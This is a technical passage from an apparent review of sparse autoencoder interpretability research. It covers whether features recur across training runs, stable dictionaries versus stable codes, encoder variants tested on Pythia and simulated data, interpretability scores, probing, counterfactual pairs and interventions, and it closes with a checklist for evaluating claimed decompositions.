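A result from Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, complicates the rotation account. They trained TopK autoencoders with 8,192 features on Pythia 70M and called a feature stable if it had a match in both of two other runs. After a billion tokens, 64% of features were stable when 64 were active per token and 56% when 128 were active, but only 3% when 256 were active, where most of the features had died.

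Features with many close neighbours were more stable than those with few. The researchers had expected the opposite, because a crowded region seemed to leave more room for rotation. They measured crowding as a feature's average cosine with its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. A random stable feature scored higher on this measure than a random unstable one about 82% of the time.

Crowded features might have more neighbours that could match by accident, so Lim and colleagues compared when the features were active. Stable features and their matches were active on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, while the correlation with the second-best match was at most 0.03. Accidental matches would not produce this pattern. The findings on crowding and on subspaces can both be true, since a set of features can share a subspace without being close neighbours in it.

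### Stable dictionaries with unstable codes

Most of these comparisons concern the dictionary, whereas Nelson and colleagues also compare the codes. In symbols, their definition of a nearly identifiable autoencoder requires that two independent runs, with dictionaries Â and Â′ and codes ŝ(x) and ŝ′(x), satisfy

‖ŝ(x) − Πŝ′(x)‖ ≤ ε₁ for almost every x
‖Â − Â′Πᵀ‖ ≤ ε₂

for small tolerances ε₁ and ε₂ and some matrix Π that only reorders features and flips signs.

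A stable dictionary does not guarantee stable codes. The proof by Nelson and colleagues uses a dictionary with four columns in one plane, for example (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.89, 0.45) and (0.45, 0.89). If two features can be active at once, the activation (1, 1) has two possible codes, (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0.75, 0.75), which share no active features.

The restricted isometry property (RIP) would exclude such cases but is too hard to check, so Nelson and colleagues use an approximate version. It requires the RIP inequality, with constant δ, to hold only for vectors whose non-zero entries lie in S, the set of features active on either of two random inputs. They measure how close a dictionary comes to meeting this requirement by averaging (λᵢ − 1)², where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the matrix of inner products between the dictionary columns in S. The average is zero if the columns are perpendicular.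 In practice, they use a single input and take S to be the 2k features with the largest encoder outputs.

Nelson and colleagues' main theorem is that two autoencoders have nearly the same dictionary and codes if both satisfy this condition with δ < 1 and both reconstruct the data accurately enough. The combinations of active features must also vary enough that, for every feature, some two inputs have only that feature in common, much like the singleton intersection property for dictionary learning. The non-zero values must vary enough too. When they formalised the proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, they found that their original version of this last assumption was too weak and replaced it.

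With 40 active features and δ = 0.75, the theorem requires a reconstruction error of at most about 0.2% of an activation's length. The errors on Pythia 160M were around 40%, so the theorem does not guarantee stability for these autoencoders, though it does explain which properties favour it.

### Three changes to the autoencoder

Nelson and colleagues changed a standard TopK autoencoder in three ways, adding them one after another:

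1. Signed codes. The encoder keeps the k values with the largest magnitude, including negative ones, so a source that takes both signs no longer needs two opposite features.
2. A penalty on the average of (λᵢ − 1)², which pushes columns that are active together towards right angles.
3. A multistep encoder. It starts from a code of zero and repeats the update ŝ ← T(Mŝ + W(x − b)) five times, where T keeps the k largest magnitudes and M, W and b are learned.

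They tested each version on simulated data with 4,096 sources in 768 dimensions, and on Pythia 160M activations with the same number of features and dimensions. They measured the support overlap between the codes from two runs by dividing the number of features active in both by the number active in either. The table gives this overlap and the average cosine between matched columns.

| Version | Simulated: supports | Simulated: columns | Pythia: supports | Pythia: columns |
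|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.113 | 0.606 | 0.398 | 0.813 |
| Signed codes | 0.487 | 0.935 | 0.631 | 0.873 |
| + penalty | 0.487 | 0.933 | 0.526 | 0.858 |
| + multistep encoder | 0.997 | 0.999 | 0.375 | 0.797 |

With 40 active features per run, an overlap of 0.631 means about 31 are the same, and 0.398 means about 23. So on Pythia, almost half of TopK's active features differed between runs, even though its column similarity was fairly high at 0.813.

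Signed codes helped on both the simulated data and Pythia's activations. They have an advantage in the simulation because its sources are negative as often as positive, and ordinary TopK would need 8,192 features to represent them all. Pythia's activations were not built this way, so the improvement there is more informative.

On Pythia, the penalty lowered the average (λᵢ − 1)² from 0.18 to 0.11. Eighty random directions in 768 dimensions would average about 0.10, so the columns became almost as spread out as random ones, as intended. But the support overlap fell on Pythia, while on DINOv2, an image model, it rose from 0.524 to 0.585.

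The multistep encoder made the simulated codes almost perfectly repeatable. On Pythia, however, it gave the lowest overlap of the four versions despite the best reconstruction. Nelson and colleagues attribute this to optimisation, because the encoder was clearly expressive enough. A more flexible encoder may also have more ways to reach a low error.

### Dictionary or encoder

These results seem to conflict with those of Barin Pacela and colleagues, whose swap test suggested that the main limit was the dictionary rather than the encoder. Nelson and colleagues ran a similar test, replacing the trained encoder with orthogonal matching pursuit. In the simulation with signed codes, this raised the support overlap from 0.487 to 0.914, so the encoder was the limit in that case.

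The amount of data probably explains much of the difference. Nelson and colleagues trained on about 82 million simulated activations, whereas Barin Pacela and colleagues used 5,000 when they varied the number of sources. With so little data, the dictionary is too poor for any encoder to make up for it, and the encoder's weakness matters only once there is enough data to learn a good dictionary. The multistep encoder also improved the simulated dictionary, from 0.933 to 0.999, because it was used during training, and swapping encoders after training cannot reveal this effect.

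On Pythia, matching pursuit, a better solver, lowered the overlap between runs for signed codes from 0.631 to 0.398. This fits the view that the dictionary, not the solver, limits recovery from real activations. But overlap measures only agreement between runs, and one-step encoders could agree because they make the same mistakes.

### Agreement on a wrong answer

A method can give repeatable results because every run shares the same bias, as the earlier example of principal component analysis showed. Feature absorption could also be repeatable, since the sparsity penalty favours it in every run.

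ICA can also make a result repeatable without making it correct. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* proves that if a network's representations are consistent across training runs up to a linear map, applying ICA can make them consistent up to order and sign. This requires little knowledge of how the data were generated, but showing that the components are the true sources requires a further assumption about that process.

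In simulations, we can compare how well runs agree with each other to how well they agree with the truth. The first two rows of the table come from Wang and colleagues' simulation with 100 sources, and the others come from Song and colleagues. All values are average cosines between matched columns.

| Autoencoder | Between runs | With the true columns |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 100 features for 100 sources | 0.57 | 0.48 |
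| Ordered, 100 features for 100 sources | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| TopK, 160 features for 80 sources | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| TopK, 80 features for 800 sources | 0.60 | 0.75 |

The ordinary autoencoder's runs resembled each other more than they resembled the truth, which is a sign of shared errors. Suppose each learned column has a cosine of c with the true one, and the errors of different runs point in unrelated directions. Two runs would then have a cosine of about c² with each other. For c = 0.48 this is 0.23, well below the observed 0.57. Choosing the best pairs raises the similarity somewhat, but hardly enough to explain the difference. For the ordered autoencoder, c² is 0.66, which matches the similarity between runs that Wang and colleagues observed, so its remaining errors look mostly unrelated.

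In the first row, the runs agree with each other more than with the truth. This is a counterexample to Song and colleagues' description of agreement between runs as a practical lower bound on agreement with the truth. The third row shows that low agreement between runs can also understate agreement with the truth. With 160 features for 80 sources, the comparison with the truth uses only the 80 best-matching features, whereas the comparison between runs also includes the surplus ones, which can differ from run to run. Disagreement between runs therefore shows that a dictionary as a whole is unreliable, but some of its features may still be correct.

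Studies may also overstate agreement by using the same data in the same order for every run, as Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues did. This isolates the effect of the initial weights but doesn't test whether the same features would appear with a different order or sample.

Comparing different networks is a somewhat harder test. Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2026), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, replaced the neurons of vision networks with sparse codes. Alignment measured by linear regression was then generally closer, both between networks and between networks and brains. This is the expected result if the networks contain the same sources in different mixtures. However, the test assumes that the networks share sources, and autoencoders trained on both networks could still share a bias.

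### Interpretability scores

A common way to bring in outside information is to score how well a description of a feature predicts which texts activate it. Paulo and Belrose used 200 texts per feature. This score tests the code, because it depends on when the feature is active, but it provides little evidence about whether the dictionary column is right.

Features that more runs shared had higher scores on average, but some unshared features also scored well. In one run, a feature for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations scored 0.87. Its counterpart in another run had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 with it and concerned characters inside longer words. The second run may have missed a genuine source, or the first may have found a mixture that happens to be easy to describe, and the score cannot distinguish these cases.

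Gerasimov and colleagues also trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights. The autoencoders' features could still get high interpretability scores, even though hardly any were stable. A network with random weights has not learned any concepts, so the scores must reflect patterns in the input text, such as which token is present. Anyone who uses interpretability scores to identify sources assumes that a source has a short description and that anything with a short description is a source. The random network is evidence against the second assumption.

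### Labelled concepts and pairs of texts

Labels provide a more direct test because researchers choose the concept before they look at the features. In sparse probing tests on Gemma 2 2B, Barin Pacela and colleagues found that codes from an iterative solver with a learned dictionary outperformed TopK autoencoders on all eight data sets. On Pythia 70M, the same method was the only unsupervised one to beat a probe on the raw activations.

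However, probing may not be sensitive enough to judge recovery. The four autoencoders that Nelson and colleagues trained on Pythia 160M had probing accuracies between 90.6% and 90.9%, although their support overlap ranged from 0.375 to 0.631. Different codes can evidently contain the same information about a labelled concept.

Pairs of texts that differ in one respect, called counterfactual pairs, can test individual sources. If x = As and only one source changes, the difference between the activations should be parallel to one column of the dictionary, and only one entry of the code should change. Earlier tests, including the one with 27 sets of word pairs, were weaker because they only required some feature to correlate with the concept.

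The French and dogs example shows why several kinds of pairs are necessary. Its alternative code, with sources s₁ − s₂ and s₂, reproduced every activation.

| Change to the text | Original code | Alternative code |
|---|---|---|
| Translate a text about a dog into French | (0, 1) → (1, 1) | (−1, 1) → (0, 1) |
| Add a dog to a French text | (1, 0) → (1, 1) | (1, 0) → (0, 1) |

Translation changes one entry in either code, so it does not expose the error. Adding a dog changes both entries of the alternative code, which shows that its sources are still mixed. Comparing columns would be less decisive, because the alternative column for dogs has a cosine of 0.71 with the true direction, just enough to pass the usual threshold.

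The test assumes that an edit changes only one source. This is hard to arrange in text, since translating a sentence also changes its length, its word order and perhaps its formality. If several entries of the code change, the decomposition may be wrong, or the edit may have changed several sources. The test also assumes that the concept the researcher has in mind is a single source for the network.

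### Interventions

Interventions, such as steering or setting a feature to zero, test whether the network uses a feature. Jedryszek and Crook added individual columns to the activations of Pythia 70M while generating text. A language model then judged whether the output had moved towards the concept in the feature's description. Steering succeeded in 6.3% of trials for ordinary autoencoders and 13.0% for those with the weight penalty. The 13.0% figure leaves out 115 of the 300 sampled features, which had no valid description. Counting those as failures lowers it to 8.0%.

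Interpretability scores hardly predicted which interventions would succeed. The rank correlation was 0.06 without the penalty and 0.14 with it. A description can accurately capture when a feature is active even if intervening on that feature doesn't have the expected effect, which is one reason to report both tests.

A successful intervention does not prove that a direction belongs to a single source. For example, adding the alternative column for dogs also adds French, but someone who checked only for dogs would call this a success. One therefore also has to check for side effects and compare the result with that of a random direction of the same length. In signed codes, setting a feature to zero may not remove the concept, because zero need not mean that the concept is absent.

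Some conclusions do not depend on individual features. *PhysSAE* (2026) studied networks trained to solve physical equations. Matched features from different autoencoder seeds had an average cosine of only about 0.35, but a measure of how concentrated causal effects were in a few features was stable when the networks themselves were retrained. Such a measure may be trustworthy even if no single feature is, but fully establishing this would also require showing that the measure is stable across autoencoder seeds.

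### A checklist for reported decompositions

These questions can help in judging a claim that someone has recovered a network's sources:

1. Did the researchers repeat the fit with new seeds and a new data order, and what share of the whole dictionary recurred, including dead features?
2. Which matching rule and threshold did they use? An average cosine of 0.8 does not mean that 80% of features are shared.
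3. Did the codes agree as well as the columns, and did rare features agree as well as common ones?
4. Does the method recover known sources in simulations with realistic numbers of sources, active features and training examples?
5. Do the interpretability scores fall when the same method is applied to a network with random weights?
6. When a text changes in one respect, does only the expected feature change, and does this hold for several kinds of edits?
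7. Does changing the feature have the predicted effect on the output, with few side effects and a larger effect than a random direction?
8. Does the conclusion depend on individual sources, or would it also hold for any other mixture of them?
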